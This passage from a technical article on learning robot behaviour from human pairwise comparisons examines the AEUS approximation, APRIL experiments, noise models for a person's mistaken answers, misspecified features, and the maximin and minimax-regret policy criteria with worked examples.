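| B | (3, 4) | 12.5 | 0.32 | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.4 | 2 | 2.32 | 0.71 |
| H | (4, 6) | 26 | 0.19 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| V | (0, 0) | 200 | 0 | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

AEUS ranks B above H, as EUS does, but the weights behind this ranking are less accurate. For B, the inverse objectives are 0.08 for the challenger part and 2.5 for the rest, which gives the challenger part about 3% of the total weight. Its true share is 25% if all values of a between 1/3 and 1 count equally. Weighting by margins gives it 15%, because the margins are 0.2 and 1.12.

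Part of the remaining gap arises because the support vector machine allows negative weights. The example assumes that the person likes both states at least as much as the neutral one, but w⁻ gives state 2 a weight of −0.4. If all directions that fit her answer count equally, including those with negative weights, the challenger part's share is only about 10%.

B also leads H for the wrong reason. In EUS, A contributes the same amount to both scores, because B and H beat A under the same hypotheses. In AEUS, A's term is 2 when the candidate is B and 1 when it is H, which accounts for almost all of B's lead. The term is smaller for H because H is closer to A, so a gap of 1 between them requires a longer vector. AEUS thus tends to favour candidates that are unlike the incumbent, somewhat as the diversity bonus did in 2011.

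The last row of the table shows where the approximation goes wrong. The person has already rejected V in favour of A, so showing V again would teach the robot nothing. The constraint "V beats A" contradicts her answer, and with C = 100 the program returns the zero vector and a penalty of 200. The candidate's term is therefore zero, as it should be, but the incumbent's term stays at 2, and V scores higher than H. EUS can't rank V above H if H has any chance of beating A, because adding an option never lowers the value of what the person would select. Including the neutral state as a third feature gives the same order, with scores of 2.38 for B, 2 for V and 1.18 for H. The error does no harm while B is available, but a robot that could only perform A, H and V would ask about V again.

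The value of C, which was 1 in the 2011 experiments, also matters. At that value, the penalty for violating the constraints in the program for "B beats A" would be too small to make the optimal solution satisfy them. The program would return (0, 1/2), under which V is better than A, so the vector meant to represent the challenger part would contradict the person's answer.

### New states

AEUS does solve the problem that led to the diversity bonus. Suppose a candidate N would spend its whole run in a state that the robot has never visited. The single max-margin vector from the person's answer gives this state a weight of zero, so N's estimated value is zero, while A's is 0.8. But when the robot adds "N beats A", the program has to give the new state a positive weight. The solution is (0.5, −1, 1.5), where the last number is the new state's weight. N's term is then 0.86 and the incumbent's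 is 2, for an AEUS of 2.86. That is higher than B's score, so the robot would try the new state first.

The 2011 method had to keep adjusting the weight of its bonus, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure. AEUS needs no such adjustment, but the value it assigns to a new state comes from the utility gap of 1 that the program requires, not from any belief about how good the state might be.

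### Policies whose runs differ

A policy's average feature vector is enough to compute its expected utility but not its EUS, because the person sees one particular run and compares it with the incumbent. Suppose a policy performs B half the time and V the other half. Its EUS is the average of the scores for B and V, which is 0.688. A behaviour that always produced the policy's average feature vector, (0, 3/4), would have an EUS of only 0.679. The second figure is lower because averaging the features first leaves out the chance that the person will see the better of the two runs.

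For this reason, Akrour and colleagues average AEUS over trajectories. In one test they used 11 trajectories per candidate policy, which means solving 22 support vector machines to score each candidate. They suggest reducing the computation with a statistical race, which stops testing a candidate as soon as it is clearly behind. *Interactive Robot Education*, a later paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, instead optimises the EUS of the average trajectory, which is a lower bound on the average EUS and takes much less computation.

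### The artificial ranking task

Akrour and colleagues first tested AEUS without a robot. In each run, they drew the expert's true weight vector at random from the unit sphere and generated 1,000 candidates whose absolute feature values summed to one. At each step, the method picked the candidate with the highest AEUS, and the simulated expert compared it with the best one so far. They measured performance by the true utility of the best candidate so far. They repeated the test with 10, 20, 50 and 100 features and averaged the results over 101 runs.

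The APRIL paper compared AEUS with three alternatives. The first estimated EUS from 10,000 weight vectors sampled from the version space. The second picked candidates at random. The third, Max-Coord, ignored the expert's answers and picked the remaining candidate with the largest single feature value.

AEUS performed well and stayed close to the sampled estimate, but as the number of features grew, the approximation became worse and random choice caught up. The sampled estimate is also a weaker standard of comparison in high dimensions, because the researchers used 10,000 samples whether there were 10 features or 100. A small gap between AEUS and the sampled estimate therefore doesn't show that AEUS is close to the true EUS.

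Max-Coord did surprisingly well in the early steps, especially with few features, but got worse as the number of features grew. The shape of the candidate set probably explains this. If each candidate's feature values add up to one, the best possible candidate puts everything on the feature with the largest weight. With ten features, the most concentrated of 1,000 random candidates has about 64% of its total on one feature, so Max-Coord starts with candidates close to that form. With 100 features, the most concentrated candidate has only about 11% of its total on one feature.

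The task tests the criterion in isolation. The candidates are already feature vectors, so the method doesn't have to search for parameters that produce them, and each candidate always looks the same to the expert.

### Mountain car and cancer treatment

The full algorithm was tested on two standard problems. In mountain car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The policy takes the car's position and speed and chooses its acceleration. Of two runs, the simulated expert prefers the one that reaches the top sooner, or the one that comes closer if neither gets there within 1,000 time steps.

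In the cancer problem, the policy chooses a drug dose between 0 and 1 each month for a year. The patient starts with a tumour of size 1.3 and no toxicity, and the simulation includes a risk of death. With s for tumour size, x for toxicity and a for the dose, the next month's values are

s′ = s + 0.15 max(x, x₀) − 1.2(a − 0.5) + noise,

x′ = x + 0.1 max(s, s₀) + 1.2(a − 0.5) + noise,

where s₀ and x₀ are the starting values and the dose affects s only while there is a tumour. The simulated expert prefers the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year.

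While there is a tumour, a higher dose shrinks it by exactly as much as it raises toxicity, so the dose has no immediate effect on the sum that the expert cares about. The dose matters later because toxicity makes the tumour grow faster and because, once the tumour is gone, a low dose reduces toxicity without making the tumour grow back. The policy therefore has to get the order of the doses right.

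Both policies were small neural networks, with 37 parameters for mountain car and 397 for cancer treatment. Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration, and with CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method that repeatedly samples parameter vectors and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. They averaged the results over 101 runs.

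| Problem | Inverse reinforcement learning | APRIL | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Optimal after 7 iterations on average | Catches up after about 15 comparisons | Never catches up during the test |
| Cancer treatment | Optimal at the second iteration | Catches up after about 15 comparisons | Stays far behind, and does worse with more noise |

The cancer problem was easy for inverse reinforcement learning. Akrour and colleagues suggest that the demonstration spends much of its time in the state with no tumour and no toxicity, so the method quickly learns to give that state a high weight. In mountain car, the run stops at the top of the hill and the goal never appears among the features, so the method can only learn that every other state is bad, which takes longer.

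Fifteen comparisons contain 15 bits of information, since each answer is one of two possibilities. A demonstration contains far more, and someone has to know how to produce it. Inverse reinforcement learning also reached the optimum on both problems, so the result doesn't show that APRIL learns a better policy. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later put the number of answers for mountain car at about 10 to 15.

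The comparison with CMA-ES is less informative than it looks. By default, CMA-ES tests 14 parameter vectors before first adjusting its search on mountain car, where the policy has 37 parameters, and 21 on cancer treatment, where it has 397. If the expert has to see each one, CMA-ES has adjusted its search only once on mountain car after 15 demonstrations, and not at all on cancer treatment. APRIL can use its model of her preferences to reject unpromising policies without showing them to her.

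That advantage comes from learning a model at all, and the 2011 method had it too. The experiments on the two problems did not compare AEUS with the earlier rule of estimated utility plus a diversity bonus, or with a random choice of what to show. Only the artificial task isolates the effect of the criterion, and it does not include the search over policies.

### Simulated experts and missing guarantees

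In all these tests, a programmed rule replaced the human expert, so the tests did not include human mistakes or impatience. In mountain car, the rule could also rank two failed runs by how close each came to the top, which a person watching 1,000 time steps might find hard. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that APRIL's long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. When the researchers tried APRIL with a real robot and human judges, they found they could not ignore such errors.

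AEUS also lacks the guarantees of EUS. A greedy choice by EUS achieves a known share of the best possible value, but the proof depends on properties that AEUS doesn't have, as V's score in the example illustrates. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge this loss and leave open how good the approximation is and whether APRIL converges.

Akrour and colleagues soon stopped using AEUS. In an experiment where a small robot had to approach another one, they described the robot's situation with 16 states and estimated EUS from 50,000 sampled weight vectors. Sampling was practical because they had defined the 16 states by hand, whereas a robot that builds its states from its own log may have hundreds.

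## When the person's answers are noisy or inconsistent

The version space treats every answer as correct. Suppose the person's true value of a is 0.8 and she has correctly preferred A to V. The robot then asks her to compare A, which is worth 0.8 to her, with B, which is worth 0.2. She presses the wrong button, so the robot records that B beats A and rules out every a above 1/2, including the true value. B is the best behaviour throughout the remaining range, from 1/3 to 1/2, so the robot performs B and she gets a quarter of the value A would have given her.

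Later answers can only remove more hypotheses. If she next compares G (half the time in state 1, half in the neutral state) with B and correctly prefers G, a must be at least 2/3. No value of a satisfies all three answers, so the version space is empty. This contradiction is the robot's first sign that the model and the answers don't fit.

### Slack in the max-margin program

The ranking support vector machine can handle contradictory answers because its slack terms let it violate an answer for a penalty. After the first two answers, the vector (3, 4) satisfies both without slack, and the robot performs B. After the third answer, no vector gives a utility gap of 1 on all three comparisons. With C = 100, the program returns (2/3, −2/3), which satisfies the two correct answers and violates the wrong one, so the robot goes back to A.

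This repair produces a single weight vector without estimating how likely that vector is to be right. The designer also has to set C, which isn't directly related to how often the person makes mistakes. The repair works less well for AEUS than for planning, because AEUS uses the program's objective as a substitute for probability, and the penalties dominate the objective once the answers contradict each other.

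### A fixed error rate

In their 2019 work on industrial sites, Wilde and colleagues replaced the hard constraint with a probability. They assumed that each answer agrees with the person's weights with probability p, which they called the person's accuracy and took to be above 1/2. After each answer, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of every weight vector that agrees with the answer by p and that of every other weight vector by 1 − p, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

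The version space has now become a probability distribution over weight vectors, called the posterior. For the three answers above, with p = 0.9 and all values of a between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start, it develops as follows:

| | After "A beats V" | After "B beats A" (wrong) | After "G beats B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a below 1/3 | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| a from 1/3 to 1/2 | 24% | 64% | 30% |
| a from 1/2 to 2/3 | 24% | 7% | 3% |
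| a above 2/3 | 47% | 14% | 60% |
| Average a | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Best behaviour on average | A | B | A |

The wrong answer still misleads the robot for one round. But it leaves 21% of the probability above 1/2, and one correct answer is enough to make the robot choose A again.

If the person compares the same pair n times and k of her answers are right, the probability on the correct side, starting from even odds, is

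1 / (1 + ((1 − p̂)/p̂)^(2k − n)),

where p̂ is the robot's estimate of her accuracy. Only the lead of right answers over wrong ones matters. With p̂ = 0.9, a lead of one gives 90% and a lead of two gives 99%. Since the lead grows without limit when p is above 1/2, Wilde and colleagues can prove that the robot eventually finds the best path, provided it keeps asking informative questions. The proof gives no speed. It also relies on errors that are independent of each other, so that repeating a question helps.

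In simulations with 26 to 52 user-defined rules and 30 questions, the correct region reached a probability of about 0.6 in 80% of trials when one answer in ten was wrong. When two in ten were wrong, only 42% of trials converged. Overestimating or underestimating the person's accuracy by 0.1 made very little difference. One reason is that, for any assumed accuracy above 1/2, the most probable weight vectors under this model are those that contradict the fewest answers.

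### Errors that grow as the options get closer

Using a fixed error rate means assuming that the person is as likely to answer wrongly on a near tie as on an obvious choice. Akrour and colleagues (2014) point out that comparisons are hardest at the start of training, when all the robot's demonstrations are about equally bad, and near the end, when they are all about equally good.

For two options, the logistic model of her mistakes is also called the Bradley–Terry model. With z = w · (u − v) for the utility gap and γ for her reliability, it gives

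P(she prefers u to v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γz)).

In this model the scale of the weights now matters, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling γ. Wilde and colleagues object that this makes a person's apparent accuracy depend on the units of the features. For their comparisons, they had to tune the model's reliability parameter by hand in each scenario until about 90% of answers were correct.

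Akrour and colleagues use a simpler curve. Above some threshold δ, the person never errs, and below it her chance of choosing correctly falls in a straight line to one half:

P(she prefers u to v, given δ) = 1/2 + z/(2δ) if |z| < δ, 1 if z ≥ δ, and 0 if z ≤ −δ.

The robot doesn't know δ, so it assumes that any value from 0 to M is equally likely and draws a new value for each answer. If δ were fixed for the whole session, a single abnormally large mistake could stop the robot from identifying an otherwise consistent set of preferences. Drawing a new value each time also allows for a person who changes her mind, or for several people taking turns, though it may slow learning.

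Averaging over δ removes it from the formula. If δ is below |z|, which has probability |z|/M, the answer is certain to be right. Otherwise the robot averages the straight-line formula over the remaining values. The result is

P(she prefers u to v) = 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + log(M/|z|)),

where z counts as M if it is larger than M, and as −M if it is below −M. Starting from equal weight on all directions, the posterior after t answers is proportional to the product of these probabilities:

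p(w) ∝ ∏ᵢ [1/2 + (zᵢ/2M)(1 + log(M/|zᵢ|))],

with zᵢ the gap under w between the behaviour she preferred in comparison i and the one she rejected. The chances of a wrong answer under each model, measured in the utilities of the running example, are:

| Utility gap | Fixed rate, p = 0.9 | Bradley–Terry, γ = 5 | Bounded noise, M = 1 | Bounded noise, M = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
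| 0.3 | 10% | 18% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

If her answers have no noise, comparing A with H gives the robot the same information as comparing A with B, because both answers depend only on whether a is above 1/2. When her answers are noisy, the size of the gap between the options also matters. If a is 0.8, the gap is 0.3 for H and 0.6 for B, so her answer about B is much more reliable.

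Like hard constraints, the bounded model can permanently rule out the true weights. Her mistaken preference for B over A has a gap of 0.6 under the true weights, so with M = 1/2 the true value of a gets probability zero and never recovers. M has to be larger than the gap in any mistake she might make. The advantage of M is that a designer can think about it in units of utility. Akrour and colleagues give the example of time shares with weight vectors of length one, where utilities can differ by at most √2. Setting M to half of that assumes she never misjudges a gap of more than half the maximum.

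### Averages over the posterior

When answers are noisy, the robot can still plan by expected utility, and the expected utility of u is still E[w] · u, but E[w] is now the posterior mean instead of the centroid of a region. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues noted that there is no feasible set when the user can make mistakes. Their robot averages a finite sample of weight vectors, each weighted by its posterior probability, and returns the path that is optimal for that average.

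Under the fixed-rate and Bradley–Terry models, no hypothesis reaches probability zero, so the answers alone can't establish that one behaviour is necessarily preferred to another.

EUS splits into two criteria. The noise-free version averages the utility of the better option, as before, but over the posterior. The noisy version averages the utility of the option the person would actually pick, mistakes included. For any one weight vector, the difference between them is the utility gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong answer. Small gaps produce many cheap mistakes and large gaps produce few expensive ones. Under the bounded model the product peaks at a gap of about 0.28M, where she errs 18% of the time and loses about 0.051M on average. Akrour and colleagues therefore obtain

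EUS without noise − L ≤ EUS with noise ≤ EUS without noise, where L ≈ M/19.64.

The best EPU with noise can't exceed the best EPU without it, because unreliable answers are never worth more than reliable ones. Without noise, the best EPU equals the best EUS, which is at most L above the best EUS with noise. The best EUS with noise is therefore within L of the best EPU with noise. The pair that maximises the simpler, noise-free EUS also has an EPU within L of the best when answers are noisy. For Bradley–Terry errors, the formula that Astudillo and colleagues derive gives a corresponding bound of 0.28/γ for pairs and 0.60/γ when the robot shows four options.

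How useful such a bound is depends on how much the robot can gain by asking. With M = 1, L is 0.051, but in the running example, with a between 1/3 and 1, the best question was worth only 1/24, or 0.042, so the guarantee would allow a question with no value at all. The actual loss can be smaller than L. Noise lowers EUS from 0.708 to 0.678 for the pair A and B, and from 0.688 to 0.650 for A and H. The 0.650 is less than the 0.667 the robot gets by performing A without asking.

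### The e-puck and its expert

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues built this noise model into interactive Bayesian policy search. The robot represents the posterior as a large sample of weight vectors and updates each vector's probability after every answer. To choose a demonstration, it draws one weight vector and finds the best policy for it by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then averages the weight vectors under which that policy's average behaviour beats the incumbent, and plans again using the result. Repeating this step never lowers the noise-free EUS but can stop at a local optimum, so the robot restarts from several draws. Unlike APRIL, this procedure needs a model of how actions change the robot's state.

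The test used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera. It had to approach a stationary robot whose lights were on and line up with it precisely, as a swarm robot would before docking. The 16 hand-made states combined five distances with three orientations, plus one for "nothing in sight". The e-puck could stay still, turn left or right, or move forward or backward. After each demonstration of 80 time steps, the expert touched the e-puck's front sensors if the demonstration was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse.

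After five answers, all five runs had produced a policy that reached the goal. The researchers themselves acted as the experts, yet in one run their third answer mistakenly favoured a trajectory that had spent significantly less time at the goal. The weight of "nothing in sight" rose above all the others and the policy went wrong, but the robot recovered one round later. The researchers also blame an expert error for a drop in average performance after the sixth answer, which is hard to reconcile with a mistake at the third and such a quick recovery.

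One recovery in five runs is weak evidence for the noise model, especially because no robot without the model was given the same answers. Akrour and colleagues call the task easy because the robot can reach the target while keeping it in view.

In a companion paper on the same robot, Akrour and colleagues add a third answer. They found that the expert sometimes considered two demonstrations equally inappropriate, so they let her touch the side sensors to call them comparable. The robot then records both "u beats v" and "v beats u". Hard constraints would reduce the version space to the surface where u and v are equal. Under the noise model, the factors for the two recorded preferences multiply to give the most weight to that surface and less to vectors further from it.

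### Programming by Feedback

The 2014 paper extends the approach to more tasks. Except on the Nao, a simulated user with the bounded noise model gave the answers.

| Task | Comparisons needed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner of a 25-state grid where half of all moves fail | About 30 | 21 |
| Bring a Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot, to a target posture (13 states) | 10 | 5 |
| The same with 20 states | 24 | 5 |
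| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | 48 |
| Keep a bicycle upright, with a 210-parameter policy | 15 | 21 |

Akrour and colleagues compare the last two results with those of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, whose method needed about 15 comparisons for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. The set-ups differ, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the noise model. Wilson and colleagues also learned a distribution over policy parameters instead of utilities, which meant about five times as many unknowns for the bicycle.

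Two comparisons were enough to learn the pole task at every noise level, partly because it had only nine features. Each measured how much time the pole spent near a particular angle and speed, and one of these lay close to the balanced position. The robot also had 33,000 recorded transitions from which to learn how the cart moves. In the grid task, it had a separate weight for each state and no information about which states are neighbours, which the researchers blame for the slow progress. In the harder Nao task, even the shortest route to the target took all ten actions of a demonstration, leaving no room for a wrong move.

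The bicycle result is for M = 1, which the paper describes as low noise, although M = 1 was the noisiest setting in the grid world.

### How distrust produces mistakes

The grid-world experiment also tested what happens when the robot misjudges how reliable the person's answers are. The simulated user's answers followed the bounded model with one value of M, and the robot assumed the same value or a higher one, chosen from 1/4, 1/2 and 1. With a higher assumed value, the robot trusts her answers less and updates its posterior more slowly.

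The user's actual competence mattered most. A user with M = 1/4 whom the robot treated as M = 1 still taught it faster than a user with M = 1/2 whom it judged correctly. But the first user made more mistakes when the robot assumed M = 1 than when it assumed 1/4. Her underlying reliability was the same in both cases, but under the wrong assumption the robot learned slowly and kept showing her poor demonstrations. Their utility gaps were small, so she had trouble telling them apart and erred more often, which slowed the robot further. When the robot assumed the correct value, its demonstrations improved, the comparisons became easier and her error rate fell quickly.

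Wilde and colleagues varied the robot's estimate of the user's accuracy, but their simulated user had the same error rate on every question. Better questions could not make the user's answers more accurate, so the experiment could not have revealed this loop.

The grid-world test covered only cases where the robot trusted the person the right amount or too little. Under the bounded model, too much trust causes a different problem, since any mistake with a gap above the robot's assumed M eliminates the true weights. In their poster, Akrour and colleagues recommend limited trust because every expert they worked with made mistakes, but they warn that distrusting experts leads them to make more mistakes.

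### Noise or a missing feature

A person's answers can also look wrong because she cares about something the robot doesn't measure. Wilde and colleagues say that one advantage of their noise model is that it tolerates such answers. For example, a warehouse operator may want different routes on different weekdays, or want the robot to avoid an area for a while. If the robot has no feature for either, she appears erratic, but the robot can keep learning from her other answers.

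The objection is that such answers are not random. The person who enjoys variety, for example, consistently prefers H to both A and B. Under the fixed-rate model, every value of a except 1/2 contradicts exactly one of these two answers, so the posterior doesn't change, however often she repeats them. Under Bradley–Terry, the posterior concentrates around a = 1/2. In both cases the average value of a is 1/2, which makes A, B and H equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer H even though she chose it every time.

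*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) argues that keeping a full distribution over weights doesn't solve this problem. The distribution shows how well each hypothesis fits relative to the others, but all of them may fit badly. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table.

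One approach is for the robot to estimate how rational the person appears, together with her weights. It models the probability of her input as proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is 0 for someone acting at random and very large for someone acting perfectly. The robot maintains a joint distribution over β and the weights instead of fixing β in advance. If β comes out low for every hypothesis, the robot's features probably can't explain what she is doing, and it should learn less from her input. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces (2018)*, which takes this approach, reports significantly less unintended learning when people's corrections concerned something outside the robot's features, with no loss of performance when they didn't.

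Both papers use demonstrations or physical corrections. With comparisons, the robot could do the equivalent by estimating γ along with a. In the variety example, it would then conclude either that the person answers almost at random or that a is 1/2 and she is indifferent. Both explanations are wrong, and repeating the question would show this. If either were right, she would pick H over A only about half the time, and the chance of her picking H ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't distinguish a person whose preferences contradict each other from one whose preferences are consistent but don't serve her goal. Repeating questions can at least separate random errors from a stable preference that the features leave out, though this takes more of her time.

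Low apparent rationality also doesn't show which feature is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* considers learning new features from data, but a single correction gives very little evidence about which of many possible things the person meant. Starting with a much richer set of features enlarges the set of hypotheses, and Bobu and colleagues concede that this makes a robot more likely to explain an input fairly well with the features it has and mistake the rest for slight noise. The robot then needs more, and more varied, input to discover that no single hypothesis explains everything.

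A robot with hundreds of weights that learns from a few dozen comparisons may never reach that point. Even with one weight, the first answer can look normal. If the person who likes variety has only compared H with A, her choice of H fits every a below 1/2, and the robot's best response is B, which has no variety.

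## Guarding against the worst consistent preference

In the running example, a robot that maximises expected utility performs A, which is worth 2/3 on average. But if a is 1/3, the person gets only 1/3 from A, when B would have given her 2/3. Unlike an average, maximin and minimax regret limit how badly the robot may serve her, because they evaluate each policy at the weight vector in the version space that is least favourable to it.

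### Lowest utility and largest regret

Let u be the average feature vector of a policy and W the version space. Maximin picks the policy whose lowest utility is highest:

maximise over u: min over w in W of w · u.

Minimax regret starts from a policy's shortfall. The regret of u under the weight vector w is

regret(u, w) = max over v of (w · v) − w · u,

where v ranges over the feature vectors of all available policies. The criterion picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

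minimise over u: max over w in W of regret(u, w).

The argument for maximin is that, whatever the person wants, her utility can't fall below the policy's lowest value, often called its security level. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret, which limits her loss relative to other policies. If the chosen policy has a largest regret of δ, no other policy could have served her better by more than δ. They also argue that regret is a fairer test, because it counts against a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same hypothesis about her preferences.

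Neither criterion needs a probability distribution over the version space. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli justify a worst-case approach on the grounds that the learner knows which rewards fit the data but not how likely each one is. Under either criterion, the robot avoids choosing the measure that the centroid requires, but it still needs limits on the weights.

### Three criteria, three policies

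Suppose a policy spends a share x of its time in state 1 and the rest in state 2. (Time in the neutral state is wasted, because splitting it evenly between the other two states always adds utility.) The policy is worth

xa + (1 − x)(1 − a).

The policy's utility is linear in a, so its lowest value is at a = 1/3 or a = 1. The policy is worth 2/3 − x/3 at a = 1/3 and x at a = 1. The maximin policy maximizes the smaller of these two values, which happens when they are equal, at x = 1/2. This guarantees a utility of 1/2.

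The largest regret also occurs at one of the two ends. At a = 1 the best policy is worth 1, so the regret is 1 − x. At a = 1/3 the best policy is worth 2/3, so the regret is x/3. The two regrets are equal at x = 3/4, where the largest regret is 1/4.

| Policy | Expected utility | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 (behaviour A) | **2/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x = 3/4 | 7/12 | 5/12 | **1/4** |
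| x = 1/2 (behaviour H) | 1/2 | **1/2** | 1/2 |
| x = 0 (behaviour B) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with A, the minimax regret policy lowers both expected utility and the largest regret by 1/12. The maximin policy lowers expected utility by 1/6 and raises the lowest utility by 1/6.

If the robot can perform only A, B or H and can't mix them, it performs A under minimax regret, just as it does under expected utility. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the same pattern for deciding who should receive a treatment when the data leave its effect uncertain. In the paper, minimising the maximum regret means treating everyone or no one if the sign of the effect is known, and otherwise assigning the treatment at random with suitable odds. Without randomisation, it means adding the highest and lowest possible effects and treating if the sum is positive. Here A's advantage over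 B runs from −1/3 to 1, and the sum is 2/3, so the robot performs A.

A robot can reach x = 3/4 by dividing each run between the states, or by performing A in three runs out of four and B in the fourth. With the second method, the limit of 1/4 applies only to the average over runs, so if a is 1, every fourth run is worthless to her. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain in fields such as health care.

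### Why no single weight vector produces the hedge

Each criterion can be read as a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the person's preferences to hurt the robot. For maximin, the opponent picks a = 1/2, which makes every x worth 1/2. At any other a, the robot could get more than 1/2.

When the robot is judged by regret, the opponent gains nothing by fixing a single value of a, because a robot that knew the value would perform the best policy and have no regret. The opponent has to randomise, choosing a = 1 with probability 1/4 and a = 1/3 with probability 3/4. A robot that could see the chosen value would get 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4 on average. A robot that can't see it gets 1/2 from any x, because the average value of a is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Its expected regret is therefore 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 for every x.

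In both games the opponent's average is a = 1/2, and at that value every x is equally good. So x = 3/4, like H, is optimal for a single weight vector only when it ties with other options. An ordinary planner given a = 1/2 could just as well return B, whose largest regret is 1.

### Which choices depend on conventions

Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to a known reward, or multiplying the reward by a positive number, doesn't change which policies are optimal. But a version space contains many hypotheses, and the designer could add a different constant to each one.

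The example fixes the neutral state's weight at zero. Since time shares add up to one, the designer could just as well have subtracted a from all three weights, which makes state 1 worth zero, or 1 − a, which makes state 2 worth zero. No comparison between behaviours changes, but maximin does:

| State with weight zero | Utility of share x | Expected utility picks | Minimax regret picks | Maximin picks |
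|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral state | xa + (1 − x)(1 − a) | x = 1 | x = 3/4 | x = 1/2 |
| State 1 | (1 − x)(1 − 2a) | x = 1 | x = 3/4 | x = 1 |
| State 2 | x(2a − 1) | x = 1 | x = 3/4 | x = 0 |

The constants don't change which policy maximizes expected utility, because they add the same average amount to every policy. They also cancel in regret, since the best policy and the chosen one receive the same constant. But they can change which policy maximin chooses.

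*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem. If the designer shifts the features so that one action always has a value of zero, a maximin robot chooses that action unless another is at least as good under every hypothesis. The paper concludes that rewards need a reference point. In the example, the neutral state would be a sensible reference point if it meant that the robot was parked and the person valued that equally under every hypothesis. Maximin would then guarantee her a minimum improvement over having the robot parked.

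Multiplying the hypotheses by different positive numbers can change what all three rules choose. If the designer rescales each hypothesis so that its best policy is worth 1, regret equals 1 minus utility, so maximin and minimax regret both pick x = 2/3. Expected utility still picks A, but it picks B if the designer multiplies every hypothesis with a < 1/2 by ten. The person's comparisons can't determine these scales, so the guarantee that she loses at most 1/4 is only as meaningful as the scales the designer chose.

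Regret also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the robot can choose only x = 1 or x = 0.7. Their largest regrets are 0.1 and 0.3, so it picks x = 1. If B becomes available, the largest regret for x = 1 rises to 0.33, while x = 0.7 stays at 0.3. The robot then switches to x = 0.7, though it never chooses B, which has a regret of 1. Expected utility and maximin can't cause this kind of switch, because they score each policy on its own.

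### Computing a minimax-regret policy

Regan and Boutilier work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in which an agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. They represent a policy by its visitation frequencies, which measure how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. This is the usual linear utility, with the frequency of each state-action pair as a feature and its reward as the unknown weight. The rewards that fit what the user has said form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

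With f for the frequencies of the robot's policy, the problem is to

minimise δ, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every reward function r in the polytope.

There are infinitely many constraints, but the only ones that matter are those that pair a corner of the polytope with the best policy for that corner. Even these are usually too many to list. If each of 50 rewards lies in its own interval, the polytope has more than 10¹⁵ corners.

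The method therefore adds constraints as it needs them. A linear program called the master problem finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions. A second program then searches the whole polytope for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, and adds it to the list. Three rounds are enough for the running example:

| Round | Constraints in the master problem | Its policy | Its value of δ | Largest regret found |
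|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | x = 1 (arbitrary) | 0 | 1/3, at a = 1/3 |
| 2 | x/3 ≤ δ | x = 0 | 0 | 1, at a = 1 |
| 3 | x/3 ≤ δ and 1 − x ≤ δ | x = 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In each round, the true minimax regret lies between the values in the last two columns. When the two values are equal, the robot has found a policy that minimizes maximum regret. If it stops earlier, the gap between them limits how far its policy can be from the optimum. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, this gap shrank very quickly at first.

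The search for the worst reward function is the slow part, because it has to find r and g together and their product makes the problem non-convex. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action that records whether g takes that action in that state. Exact solutions were feasible only for small problems. Maximin needed only two linear programs, because it has no second policy to search for.

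Allowing the yes-or-no variables to take fractional values makes the search much faster. In tests on random problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10% and didn't grow with the number of states. But the relaxed search can miss the worst reward function, so its δ is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the person could lose more than δ.

Another shortcut is to consider only a finite sample of weight vectors. If the robot knows the environment's dynamics and may randomise, it can solve one planning problem per vector to find the best achievable utility, then a single linear program to find the policy that minimises the maximum regret over the sample. The guarantee covers only the sampled vectors.

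In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of candidate models, when the models may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. Their exact search method found policies as good as those from existing methods and proved its policies optimal substantially more often. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves hardness results for minimizing regret when the reward is known but the dynamics are uncertain.

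### Regret against maximin in experiments

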